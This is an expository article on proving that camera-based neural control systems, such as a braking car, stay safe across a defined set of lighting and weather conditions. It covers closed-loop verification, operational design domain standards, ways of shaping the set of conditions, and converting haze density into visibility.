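# Safety guarantees that hold over a set of lighting and weather conditions

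## What a guarantee over a set of conditions says

A safety guarantee over lighting and weather is a mathematical proof that a system that relies on a camera stays out of danger under every combination of conditions in a specified set, such as every sun height between the horizon and overhead combined with every visibility above 100 metres. Researchers in control engineering and in formal verification, the field that proves properties of programs and machines, have attempted such proofs for systems such as braking cars and taxiing aircraft. The neural network that interprets the camera image makes these proofs difficult. A training program adjusts thousands or millions of numbers until the network gives good answers on example images, and engineers cannot tell from inspecting those numbers how the network will respond to an image unlike the examples.

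A car braking for a stationary obstacle must stop in time at noon, at dusk and in fog. The road, the obstacle and the brakes stay the same, but the camera images change. At dusk the obstacle may be a dark shape against a bright sky, and in fog it may hardly stand out.

### The closed loop

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, used this braking task as a test case for verification, and Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, give its equations. The state of the system, written s, consists of two numbers: the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v of the car. A camera takes an image of 32 by 32 pixels. A perception network computes an estimate of the distance from that image. A controller, which is another neural network, takes the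 estimate and the true speed and outputs a braking command u between 0 (no braking) and 1 (full braking). The car then moves for 0.05 seconds according to

d′ = d − 0.05 · v

v′ = v − 0.05 · (2.53 + 5.40 · u)

and the camera takes the next image from the new position. Even without braking the car loses 2.53 metres per second each second, and with full braking it loses 7.93. Engineers call this repeated cycle a closed loop, because the image determines the action and the action changes what the camera sees next.

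Whether a perception error matters depends on the loop. At 20 metres per second, the car travels only one metre between a bad image and the next one. But suppose glare makes the perception network overestimate the distance for half a second, starting 30 metres from the obstacle, and the controller does not brake during that time. The car then has about 20 metres left but needs about 22 to stop, so no later action can prevent the collision. A proof of safety therefore has to cover whole runs of the loop, not just the perception network's accuracy on separate images.

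### The claim and its quantifiers

Let h(s, ξ) stand for the camera. Given a state s and a condition ξ (the Greek letter xi), h returns the image that the camera takes. The condition covers whatever changes the image without belonging to the state, such as the height of the sun or the density of the fog. The capital letter Ξ stands for the environmental uncertainty set, the set of physical conditions over which an engineer claims the guarantee. The claim is then:

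*For every starting state in I and every ξ in Ξ, the system reaches no unsafe state.*

In the braking task, I contains distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, the unsafe states are those with d ≤ 0, and a run lasts 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. If f stands for the equations of motion, u for the perception network and controller together, A for the unsafe states and T for the number of steps, the claim in symbols is

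s(t+1) = f( s(t), u( h( s(t), ξ(t) ) ) )

∀ s(0) ∈ I, ∀ ξ(0), …, ξ(T−1) ∈ Ξ, ∀ t ≤ T: s(t) ∉ A

where ∀ means "for every" and ∈ means "in". One way to read this is as a game against an opponent who knows both networks, picks the starting state, and then picks a condition at each step. The claim is true if the opponent has no way to cause a collision. One losing combination refutes it, and a million successful runs do not establish it. The formula lets the condition change from step to step. It includes, as a special case, weather that stays the same for the whole run.

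The claim does not hold over the whole of I, because a car that starts five metres from the obstacle at full speed will hit it in any weather. Both groups therefore divide I into 10,000 cells, each covering a small range of distances and speeds, and check whether the claim holds in each cell separately.

Avoiding the unsafe states is also not enough, because a car can avoid the obstacle for the full 11.9 seconds and still be rolling towards it at the end. Akinwande and colleagues add the requirement that the system reach a goal, which here means standing still. For every starting state, there must be a step at which the car has stopped. This step may depend on the starting state but must be the same for all conditions.

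### Tests, averages and worst cases

This guarantee is easy to confuse with two other claims that engineers make about the same loop. Suppose a car stops in time under every condition in Ξ except when the sun is within five degrees of the horizon and fog cuts visibility below 150 metres. Suppose this combination occurs in one run out of a thousand.

| Claim | Requirement | What this car does | Result |
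|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | Safe for some chosen ξ: clear noon, clear dusk, fog at noon | Stops short in all three runs | Pass |
| Average | Safe with probability at least 0.99 when ξ follows the distribution of real conditions | Stops short in 99.9% of runs | Pass |
| Worst-case guarantee | Safe for every ξ in Ξ | Hits the obstacle in fog with a low sun | Fail |

Dusk alone is harmless to this car and so is fog alone, so a test plan that varies one condition at a time misses the failure. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), who surveyed safety validation, describe the usual practice as a search in simulation for disturbances that make the system violate its specification. A search that finds none does not prove that none exist, although how much uncertainty remains varies. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, looked for the density of haze at which a network begins to misread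 speed-limit signs. Their testing method checks individual haze levels, while their proof covers all levels from zero up to a bound. Both methods gave the same threshold on the 30 images where they ran both, though they warn that this may not hold for other images. The network was small and only haze varied, which is about as favourable to testing as a case can be.

A guarantee about an average assumes that ξ is drawn from a probability distribution. Badings (2025) makes the same distinction for probabilistic models in general, between an analyst who knows only the set of possible values and protects against the worst of them, and one who also knows how likely each value is. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, prove claims about averages for a closed loop much like the car's, with the environment drawn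 at random at each step. Their lower bound on the probability of a safe run applies to the environment that supplied the data. For a new environment, they compute a second probability, that the system's behaviour there still falls within what the model allows, and the guarantee weakens as that probability drops. A worst-case guarantee doesn't depend on how often each condition occurs, so it still holds if the car moves from a dry region to a foggy coast, as long as the conditions stay inside Ξ.

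Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) make a serious case against insisting on the worst case in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. They argue that a few rare events account for a disproportionate share of the ordinary performance that worst-case methods sacrifice. They propose a compromise that ignores a fraction ρ of the disturbances and takes the largest loss over the rest, rather than over all of them. With ρ at one per cent and disturbances weighted by their real frequencies, the car in the table passes. Whether that is acceptable depends on which disturbances are ignored. Robey and colleagues tested their method on digits, house numbers and small photographs, where a rare error does far less harm than a collision. Still, a worst-case result gives no information about how often failures occur, so the verdict would also be "fail" if the car crashed in one run out of three.

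Accuracy on ordinary images can be much higher than accuracy in the worst case. In *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018) examined a digit classifier that was right on 93% of ordinary test images. For 100 images that it labelled correctly, they checked whether the label stayed the same under every combination of a slight brightening and a change in contrast of at most one per cent. It did for two of them. Their general procedure also includes a layer that lets each pixel vary slightly on its own, so some of the failures may come from noise rather than lighting.

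### Why limits on pixel changes do not cover weather

Much of the research on verifying image networks also proves claims about every member of a set, but the set is different. It contains all images in which no pixel differs from a given original by more than a small amount r. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) uses a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and defines this set with the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change in any pixel. The set is called a ball of radius r. If the network gives every image in the ball the same label, it is robust at the original image.

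A ball around a clear image must be large to contain the same scene in haze. In a simple model, haze moves each pixel part of the way towards the colour of the haze. White haze of density 0.5 moves a black pixel from 0 to 0.5 and a mid-grey one from 0.5 to 0.75, and leaves only white pixels unchanged. If the scene has any black in it, the ball needs a radius of 0.5 to contain the hazy image. But a blank grey picture with every pixel at 0.5 lies within 0.5 of every possible image, so it is in both the ball around a picture of a 30 km/h sign and the ball around a picture of an 80 km/h sign. No network can give the blank picture both labels, so no network that tells the two signs apart can be robust at this radius for both. Kouvaros and Lomuscio illustrate the same difficulty with a handwritten digit. By their measure of distance, a brightened copy that is still legible lies 17.16 from the original,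 while a copy covered in random noise lies closer, at 16.02.

The ball's shape is as much a problem as its size. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. The ball lets each of them vary independently, whereas haze moves them all together along a single line, and its density determines the position on that line. A proof about haze has to cover far fewer images, all of which a camera might plausibly take.

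A pixel guarantee does cover very thin haze, because haze of density 0.002 changes no pixel by more than 0.002. In *DeepCert*, a pixel change of 0.002 was enough to make one network misclassify a speed-sign image, but the same network withstood haze up to a density of 0.623, about 300 times as dense. A second network tolerated a larger pixel change on that image (0.006) but less haze (0.525). An engineer choosing by the pixel measure would pick the network that fails in thinner haze. On another image, the pixel measure was 0.002 for both networks, but one withstood twice as much haze as the other. *DeepCert* reports only selected images and two small networks, so its figures show that the two rankings can disagree, but not how often.

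*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) found a similar difference in an aviation network, which was much more sensitive to independent pixel noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. Pixel guarantees remain useful against tampering, because an attacker can change pixels one by one. For changes in the physical scene, the usual remedy is to bound the physical quantity instead. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) describes this approach for rotated images, where the analyst bounds the angle of rotation, which determines how the pixels change. A set Ξ bounds sun height and visibility in the same way.

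### What a proof establishes

Proving the claim requires a description of the images the camera can produce, but the real camera h has no formula. Cai and colleagues give the example of a requirement about "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead". Those images depend on the car's paint, the weather and everything else on the road, and nobody knows how to write the set down. Researchers therefore replace h with an image model g(s, z), a formula or trained network that produces an image from the state s and some inputs z. These inputs range over a set Z that stands in for Ξ.

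To verify a cell of starting states, a program computes bounds on all the images that g can produce, the braking commands that could follow, and the states that could result. For example, if a car is 30 metres away at 20 metres per second and the bounds place the command between 0.4 and 0.9, then after one step the distance is 29 metres and the speed is between 19.63 and 19.77 metres per second. The next step starts from that whole range. The computed set is an over-approximation, which means it contains every possible outcome and perhaps some impossible ones. If it includes no unsafe states, no possible outcome is unsafe and the cell is verified. If it does include unsafe states, they may all be impossible outcomes. The cell is falsified if a simulated run ends in a collision, but a tighter computation may still verify it, and otherwise it stays unresolved. The method can raise false alarms,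 but it is sound, meaning that within its own model it never declares an unsafe case safe.

How well the result applies outside the model depends on the proof, the image model and the set of conditions. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) describes the step from model to reality as an implication. If a statement about the model is proven, and the assumptions linking the model to the real system hold, then a statement about the real system follows. If an assumption fails, the car may still be safe, but the proof no longer gives a reason to believe it.

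The proof itself is probably the least worrying of the three, but Akinwande and colleagues state that they do not claim soundness against rounding errors in the software that computes their bounds.

The image model is harder to validate. The result would apply to the real camera if, in every state, g could produce under Z every image that h can produce under Ξ. Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely their model's images match simulated camera images, but they say that no formal guarantee relates the model to the camera it replaces. Authors in this field often leave such assumptions unstated. Li and colleagues collected assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, and found that 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, while 53.8% concerned modelling.

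A proof over sun height and fog does not cover snow. Engineers usually start from the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work, but the set covered by the proof can be much smaller than the set described. Akinwande and colleagues describe Ξ in the braking task as covering lighting and weather, but the image model they trained for the colour version of the task varies only the height of the sun.

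## Choosing the conditions and their ranges

To prove a claim about Ξ, an engineer must first define Ξ by choosing which conditions it covers, in what units and between what limits. For road vehicles, the starting point is the operational design domain (ODD), as defined in SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation. Guidance from the University of York quotes that definition and gives environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions as examples, but the definition doesn't specify how to measure them.

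Later standards fill that gap. BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), usually called PAS 1883, divides an ODD into scenery (roads, junctions and other fixed things), dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself) and environmental conditions. These are its main entries for conditions that change a camera image:

| Condition | Measure | Classes |
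|---|---|---|
| Rain | Millimetres per hour | Light: below 2.5; moderate: 2.5 to 7.6; heavy: 7.6 to 50; violent: 50 to 100; cloudburst: above 100 |
| Snowfall | Visibility, when snow alone reduces it | Light: above 1 km; moderate: 0.5 to 1 km; heavy: below 0.5 km |
| Fog, dust, smoke | Meteorological optical range in metres | None |
| Ambient light | Lux | Day: above 2,000; low ambient light: 1 to 2,000; night: below 1 |
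| Sun | Elevation in degrees, and position | In front, behind, left or right |
| Cloud | Oktas (eighths of the sky) | Clear: 0 to 1; partly cloudy: up to 7; overcast: 8 |

Meteorological optical range is the distance over which the air weakens a beam of light from a standard lamp to 5% of its original strength. In fog with an optical range of 100 metres, about 41% of the light from an obstacle 30 metres away gets through to the camera.

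PAS 1883 includes an example from an off-road trial that the Capri project held at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The vehicle could operate in wind up to 15 metres per second, rain up to 10 millimetres per hour, and light or moderate snow, by day and by night.

BSI withdrew this edition in March 2025. Much of its content had gone into an international standard, ISO 34503, and BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) is a guide to applying that standard. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022) is the draft of ISO 34503, and *Road Vehicles* (2023) is the final version. The draft keeps the same three headings and adds that whoever writes an ODD must provide an objective measurement for every condition in it, which matters for proofs.

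In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term ODD for any system with a machine-learned component. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) quotes several of EASA's objectives. An applicant for approval should define the parameters of the component's ODD and trace them to the operating conditions of the whole aircraft. The applicant should also confirm that the ODD is appropriate and verify that the trained model is stable over all of it. This last objective is close to the claim's "for every ξ", although its wording seems to allow testing. The applicant chooses the parameters and their limits.

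### Conditions that nobody listed

The Capri trial's list of permitted weather does not mention fog, so whether the vehicle may drive in fog depends on how the list is read. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes restrictive from permissive definitions. A restrictive definition includes only the conditions it names, which would rule out fog, while a permissive one includes everything it does not explicitly exclude, which would allow it. OpenODD, a format for writing operational design domains, supports both. According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025), an engineer can choose one mode for the whole list or set the mode separately for each condition.

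A proof can support only the restrictive definition, because it covers only the conditions that the image model varies. Under a permissive definition, the developer would also claim safety in dust, smoke from a burning field and headlight glare off a wet road, without having examined any of them.

Restrictive definitions can also admit more than their writers intended. Under both PAS 1883 and the ISO draft, a developer who lists a general condition accepts everything that falls under it. Listing only "rain" therefore includes cloudbursts of more than 100 millimetres per hour. In ISO's example, the developer of a system that can handle only light rain has to specify light rain, with its limit of 2.5 millimetres per hour.

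### From words to intervals

A verification program needs numbers, so "light rain" can be expressed as the interval from 0 to 2.5 millimetres per hour. A rainfall figure is an average, and BSI requires the developer to state the period and area it covers, such as one minute at a rain gauge, because rain varies within seconds and over tens of metres. At a given instant, the rain at the vehicle's exact position may be much heavier than the average.

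This matters for a camera that takes a picture every 0.05 seconds, as in the braking task. Suppose rain falls at 10 millimetres per hour for ten seconds and at 0.4 for the other fifty. The average for the minute is 2, so the weather counts as light rain throughout. But the camera takes 200 pictures during the burst, and all of them lie outside a set with an upper limit of 2.5. The limit in the proof therefore needs to be higher than the limit in the ODD, and finding out how much higher requires measuring rainfall over short periods.

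"Dusk" can reasonably be defined in at least two ways, as BSI's low ambient light, between 1 and 2,000 lux, or as civil twilight, when the sun is between the horizon and six degrees below it. The lux range also covers times outside twilight, because a thick storm cloud can bring the light below 2,000 lux in the early afternoon and street lamps can keep a road above 1 lux all night. The right choice depends on which perception errors the engineer is concerned about. Lux is the better measure for errors caused by noise in dark images, but for glare the engineer needs the sun's elevation and its direction relative to the car.

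Some entries have no numerical scale. PAS 1883, for example, gives four positions for the sun, which an engineer can replace with an angle from 0 to 360 degrees. For a true category, such as a dry or wet road, the engineer has to run the proof once for each value. Three classes of cloud, two of road surface and two of street lighting give twelve combinations, each with its own ranges for the remaining conditions.

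The ISO draft also permits limits on duration, such as at most two minutes of heavy rain. An interval for ξ cannot express such a limit, because an interval bounds the value at each moment separately, while the limit depends on the sequence ξ(0), ξ(1), ….

### Boxes and their corners

Once every condition has an interval, the simplest set allows all combinations. With the sun's elevation e between 0 and 90 degrees and the visibility V between 100 and 2,000 metres, this set is

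Ξ = [0, 90] × [100, 2000]

Such a set is called a box. Describing it takes only two numbers per condition, and a reader can check each range without knowing the others.

A box ignores how conditions depend on one another, so it usually contains combinations that never occur. For example, a box over rain and cloud includes a cloudburst from a clear sky, and a box over sun elevation and ambient light includes an overhead sun at 1 lux. A box over snowfall and visibility includes heavy snow with visibility of two kilometres, which is impossible by definition because BSI classes snow as heavy only when visibility is below 500 metres.

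If the system is safe for every ξ in the box, it is safe for every ξ in the box that can occur, so a proof remains valid even if the box includes impossible combinations. But those combinations can prevent a proof, because if the car would collide in heavy rain from a clear sky, the claim over the box is false even if the car is safe in all weather that can occur.

This problem grows with the number of conditions. Rescale each interval so that it runs from −1 to 1, with the middle of the range at 0, and consider the largest ball that fits inside the resulting cube. It contains the points whose squared deviations from the middle add up to at most 1, so if one condition is near its limit, the others must stay near the middle. For n conditions, the ball fills the following share of the cube:

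π^(n/2) / (2ⁿ · (n/2)!)

where the factorial has its standard extension to halves when n is odd. The share is 79% for two conditions, 16% for five and 0.25% for ten. With ten conditions, nearly all of the box lies outside the ball, where the deviations are large in combination. A program that cuts the box into small equal pieces and checks each one spends nearly all its time there.

These are shares of volume, not of time on the road. Conditions in the corners may still occur, and a corner such as thick fog with a low sun may be the most dangerous part of the box.

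### Cutting corners off

One way to remove a corner is to add linear constraints to the box. The result is a polytope, a set that linear inequalities define. The car in the earlier table hits the obstacle when the sun is within five degrees of the horizon and visibility is below 150 metres. The constraint

e/10 + (V − 100)/100 ≥ 1

removes all of these conditions. With the sun on the horizon, it requires a visibility of at least 200 metres. The requirement falls as the sun rises and reaches the box's own limit of 100 metres at 10 degrees. The constraint cuts off a triangle with twice the area of the failing rectangle, so half of what it removes was safe. An engineer could instead use two boxes, one with the sun above five degrees and one with visibility of at least 150 metres. Together they leave out only the failing rectangle, but each needs its own proof. Christensen and colleagues describe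 the general form as a union of polytopes that do not overlap. Because their sides are flat, polytopes can only approximate a curved dependency.

An engineer may exclude a combination of extreme conditions from the set because it cannot occur or because the system will not operate in it. Weather records or physics can support the first reason. The second requires a way to recognise the combination on the road and a rule for what the car does when it occurs.

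Some constraints link the conditions to the state. BSI gives the example of a vehicle with a maximum speed of 70 miles per hour in dry weather and 40 in rain. Speed is part of the state s in the braking task, so this rule makes the starting states depend on the weather. The simplest solution is to use one proof for dry weather with speeds up to 70 and another for rain with speeds up to 40.

Robust optimisation, the field that looks for decisions that remain acceptable for every possible value of uncertain data, offers another way to trim corners. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim introduced it in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). To apply their idea to weather, give each condition a number w between 0, its most benign value, and 1, its worst. A box allows every w to equal 1 at once. A budget set adds a single constraint:

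w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ ≤ B

With five conditions and a budget B of 2, two conditions may reach their worst values while the other three stay benign, or four may go halfway to theirs while the fifth stays benign. The allowed combinations fill 22.5% of the box. With B = 5, the whole box is allowed.

Bertsimas and Sim supported the budget by arguing that if uncertain quantities vary independently and symmetrically around their expected values, many of them are unlikely to turn out badly together. Weather does not fit the assumption of independence well. Rain tends to come with cloud, wet roads and poor visibility, so a budget of 2 excludes a storm in which all four are near their worst values. It still allows the cloudburst from a clear sky, which uses only one unit. A budget makes more sense for factors with separate causes, such as dirt on the lens, the colour of the obstacle and the height of the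 sun.

### A region built from recorded conditions

Recorded conditions can also determine the shape of the set. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) divide an ODD into a taxonomy and an ontology. The taxonomy is the parameters and their ranges, which together form a box. The ontology is the relations between the parameters, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. Experts can often state the ranges, but Christensen and colleagues argue that relations that depend on something as complex as weather are almost impossible to define beforehand, so their method derives the relations from data.

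The simplest shape around a set of records is the convex hull, the smallest set without dents or holes that contains them all. If the records come from clear days and clear nights, the hull also includes everything in between, whether or not anyone has observed it. Christensen and colleagues avoid this by placing a smooth bump, or kernel, on each record. Let ξ₁, …, ξ_N be the records. The affinity of a new condition ξ to record i is

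αᵢ(ξ) = exp( −½ · Σₖ (ξₖ − ξᵢₖ)² / σᵢₖ² )

where the sum runs over the measured quantities, such as sun height and visibility, and σᵢₖ is the width of bump i in quantity k. The affinity is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The overall affinity combines all the records:

α(ξ) = 1 − (1 − α₁(ξ)) · (1 − α₂(ξ)) · … · (1 − α_N(ξ))

A condition with an affinity of 0.5 to each of two records, and almost none to the rest, has an overall affinity of 0.75. A condition ξ belongs to the region if its overall affinity α(ξ) reaches a threshold θ.

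The width of each bump depends on how close its record is to others. A record with close neighbours gets a bump up to √(ln N) times as wide as the median distance between neighbours, or about 2.6 times for N = 1,000 records. An isolated record gets a much narrower bump, so the region fills small gaps between closely spaced records but hardly extends beyond isolated ones.

To choose θ, the engineer sets aside some records and decides what share of genuine conditions the region may wrongly leave out, say 10%. With 999 records set aside, θ is the 100th lowest affinity among them. A future record then has at most a 10% chance of falling outside the region, if it comes from the same source as the records set aside. In tests on artificial regions with this target, between 9.85% and 10.35% of new points fell outside. The threshold does not limit the opposite error of admitting conditions that don't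 belong.

Sometimes engineers know that certain points lie outside the ODD. The method sets a ceiling on the affinity at each of these points. While the affinity at any of them exceeds the ceiling, the program takes the point with the highest affinity, finds the bump that contributes most to it, and shrinks that bump by a fixed factor. Christensen and colleagues prove that the procedure stops after finitely many steps. It guarantees exclusion only at the points the engineers supplied, so an unsafe area that contains none of them may remain inside the ODD.

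### The aviation test

Christensen and colleagues tried the method on two simplified collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. The vertical system advises the pilot to climb or descend, and the horizontal one advises a turn. Each has a known ODD, so they could check how much of it the method recovers. They used a million test points per system, half from a slightly enlarged range of the known ODD and half from near recorded points. The threshold allowed for 10% wrongful exclusion.

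| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded points | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Share of all test points inside the known ODD | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Share of admitted points inside the known ODD | Above 99.9% | Above 99% |
| Share of points inside the known ODD that the method admits | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The region includes almost nothing outside the known ODD, but it leaves out 41% of the test points inside the known ODD for the vertical system and 54% for the horizontal one. These figures are compatible with the 10% limit, because that limit applies to future records that cluster where past records did, and many of the test points lie elsewhere. Christensen and colleagues attribute the gaps to large parts of the known ODD that contain no records. Lowering the threshold almost to zero still leaves out 36.7% of the points for the vertical system and 34.5% for the horizontal one.

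A further experiment on the vertical system compared the kernel method with the convex hull. This time the ODD had a hole containing all states where the other aircraft is within 300 feet vertically and at most eight seconds from its closest approach. The hull wrongly included 54.7% of the test points from the hole, and the kernel method included 4.2%. When the researchers also gave the kernel method recorded points from the hole, marked as outside the ODD, its figure fell to 0.55%.

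The test provides limited evidence about weather. Its variables are quantities such as relative altitude and time to closest approach, which belong to the state s in the braking task. Both known ODDs are plain boxes, so apart from the artificial hole, the test could not show whether the method recovers dependencies between parameters. The number of conditions may also be a problem. In an artificial test with five dimensions and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the region included 86% of the points outside the true region. Calibrating the threshold appears to solve most of this problem. In a separate series of tests that included the five-dimensional case, the calibrated regions excluded at least 93.6% of outside points.

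Christensen and colleagues did not try to prove safety over such a region. Its boundary is curved, so an engineer using a verifier that works with boxes or linear constraints would first have to cover the region with many small boxes.

### What the records miss

A more serious weakness is that a region built from data leaves out conditions nobody recorded. In the earlier example, fog with a low sun occurs in one run out of a thousand. If a developer records 500 independent runs, there is about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) that this combination never appears. If it appears once, that run probably has no close neighbours, so its bump is narrow. The region then contains that exact combination but perhaps not slightly thicker fog or a slightly lower sun. The calibrated threshold does little to prevent this, because a rule that may exclude 10% of conditions can exclude all the rare ones. A proof over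 this region could succeed because the region omits the conditions in which the car crashes.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the region shows where records are dense, not where the system is safe. They did not test what happens when operating conditions differ from the recorded ones, such as when a developer collects data in summer and the car drives in winter. They present the method as support for expert judgement. One cautious way to combine the two is to keep the expert's ranges and use the data only to question particular corners of the box, removing a corner only when there is also a physical reason why those conditions cannot occur.

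### How wide to make the set

A proof for a set Ξ₂ also covers any smaller set Ξ₁ inside it, but a proof for Ξ₁ does not cover the rest of Ξ₂. The claim for the larger set is stronger but harder to prove, because every added condition is another way a collision could happen. For the speed-sign image on which a *DeepCert* network withstood haze up to a density of 0.623, a proof can cover densities from 0 to 0.6, but no method can prove the claim for densities from 0 to 0.7, because it is false.

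A guarantee is easier to prove over a narrower set of conditions, but the vehicle is more likely to meet conditions outside that set. The ISO draft uses the term target operational domain for the real conditions that a system may meet where it operates. In practice an ODD will not cover all of them, so the draft calls for a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle leaves its ODD. A vehicle with a limit of 2.5 millimetres of rain per hour needs this manoeuvre as soon as the rain becomes moderate. A vehicle with Capri's limit of 10 millimetres per hour can continue through moderate rain and the lower end of heavy rain. How often either vehicle would have to stop depends on the local climate.

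Developers often adjust the set of conditions, Ξ, as they work. Guidance from the University of York recommends that they consider restricting it further if they cannot demonstrate sufficient safety within the conditions they first defined. This is sensible, but an engineer can often obtain a proof by shrinking Ξ until only easy conditions remain. A valid proof for clear weather at noon may be of little use for a car that has to drive in the evening.

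The car must also be able to detect when it has crossed the limit. It can calculate the sun's elevation from the time and its position, so a limit of five degrees is easy to enforce. To enforce a limit on visibility, it has to measure the fog ahead. If that measurement can be wrong by up to 30 metres, the car has to treat any reading below 180 metres as a possible violation of a 150-metre limit.

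## Turning conditions into images by formula

A limit such as "visibility of at least 100 metres" describes the air, but a perception network receives only pixels. The simplest image model g applies a formula to a photograph, changing its pixels roughly as the condition would. The photograph fixes the state s, and the input z is a number such as haze density.

### Four formulas

Let x be the brightness of a pixel in the photograph, again on a scale from 0 to 1, and let x′ be its brightness under the new condition. In a colour image, each pixel has separate brightness values for red, green and blue.

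Brightness: x′ = x + b

Contrast: x′ = μ + c · (x − μ)

Haze: x′ = (1 − ε) · x + ε · C

Blur: x′(i, j) = Σ α(k, l) · x(i + k, j + l)

The brightness formula adds the same amount b to every pixel. The contrast formula multiplies each pixel's distance from a reference grey μ by a factor c. Haze replaces a share ε of each pixel with the haze colour C. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The indices k and l run over the nearby rows and columns, and the weights α add up to 1. In a Gaussian blur, the weights follow a bell curve centred on the pixel, and the curve's width σ determines how blurred the image looks. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) had already treated twelve image transformations this way, including several blurs.

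Haze is easy for a verifier because the original photograph is fixed. The formula can also be written x′ = x + ε · (C − x), where only ε is unknown. In white haze, a pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.2 + 0.8ε and a pixel of 0.9 becomes 0.9 + 0.1ε. An extra layer in front of the network can therefore take ε as its only input and compute all 3,072 numbers of a 32 by 32 colour image. Verifiers can already handle this layer because it computes weighted sums, as ordinary network layers do. Between these sums, many networks apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with 0.

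The same method works for brightness and contrast, with b or c as the single input. Either change can push a pixel above 1 or below 0, but two ReLUs can bring it back into range: 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x′)). Paterson and colleagues write contrast as (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε), which is not linear in ε. This is the contrast formula above with μ = 0.5 and c = 1/(1 − ε), so a verifier can use c as the input instead and cover every ε from 0 to 0.5 by letting c run from 1 to 2.

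Gaussian blur is harder because, although each blurred pixel is linear in the kernel weights, those weights depend on the blur's standard deviation σ through an exponential. According to *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), a verifier can handle blurs as long as the resulting images form a union of polytopes. The image follows a curve as σ grows, so the engineer has to enclose that curve in polytopes, which also contain images that no Gaussian blur produces.

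Haze and contrast are harder to verify if the photograph may also vary, for example because of sensor noise. Their formulas then multiply two unknowns (ε and x for haze, c and x for contrast), and most verifiers accept only linear operations. Brightness doesn't have this problem, because b is added to x.

### Searching for the breaking level

Paterson and colleagues made an early and clear statement of the whole method. They extended Marabou, a program that verifies neural networks, so that it accepts haze as an input. For a photograph with pixels xᵢ and a maximum density p, Marabou looks for a solution to four constraints:

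- y = N(x′), where N is the network and y holds its score for each label
- 0 ≤ ε ≤ p
- x′ᵢ = (1 − ε) · xᵢ + ε · C for every pixel i
- some wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one

If no solution exists, the network labels the photograph correctly at every density up to p. If Marabou finds a solution, its value of ε is a density at which the network can fail.

A binary search for the breaking level starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and checks the midpoint. If the network passes at 0.5, the search continues between 0.5 and 1, and otherwise between 0 and 0.5. After nine halvings the interval is narrower than 0.002. Binary search works here because a proof up to 0.5 also covers every lower limit, so the answer changes at only one level.

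Tests of single densities do not have this property. A small network mistook a truck in one photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, for a car at densities of 0.0723 and 0.15. It classified the truck correctly at 0.18 and 0.2, then mistook it for a bird at 0.365. The search by testing returned 0.365, so it must have found the network correct at 0.25 and then tested no lower densities. Marabou found the failure at 0.0723. This was the only disagreement that Paterson and colleagues reported for the 30 CIFAR-10 pictures they checked both ways, and there was none on the speed signs.

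For the speed signs, they trained six networks to tell seven speed limits apart in 32-by-32-pixel images. The two smallest, 1A and 1B, classified 82% and 85% of clear test images correctly, and the two largest nearly 99%. They tested all six under haze, contrast and blur, but ran formal checks only for haze, on 1A and 1B, using 30 images of a single speed limit.

The tests also showed that a high breaking level can be misleading. At ε = 1 the image is a blank rectangle in the colour of the haze, and the two largest networks label it with the same speed limit. Signs with that speed limit seem almost immune to haze because the networks give this answer even when no sign is visible. An engineer should set the upper limit p at a density where the sign is still legible.

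### From haze density to visibility

A threshold of 0.451 means little to someone writing an operational design domain. To convert it to metres, suppose that fog removes a fraction β of the light per metre over short distances. After d metres, a share exp(−βd) of the light from the sign remains. Fog also scatters daylight into the camera, and this light makes up the missing share in the colour of the fog. The density in the haze formula is therefore

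ε = 1 − exp(−βd)

This is a form of Koschmieder's law, which dates from 1924 and describes how the contrast of a distant object against the horizon fades. At the optical range V, 5% of the light remains, so exp(−βV) = 0.05. This gives V = ln(20)/β, or about 3/β, according to the World Meteorological Organization's guide *Measurement of Visibility*.

Suppose the sign is 50 metres away. On the speed-sign image numbered 114, network 1A fails at ε = 0.451, so β = −ln(0.549)/50 = 0.012 per metre and V is about 250 metres. Network 1B fails at 0.225, which corresponds to about 590 metres. The same calculation for all six images in the published table, rounded to five metres, gives:

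| Image | Pixel change, 1A | Pixel change, 1B | Haze, 1A | Haze, 1B | Visibility, 1A | Visibility, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 | 155 m | 200 m |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 | 85 m | 140 m |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 | 250 m | 590 m |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 | 165 m | 110 m |
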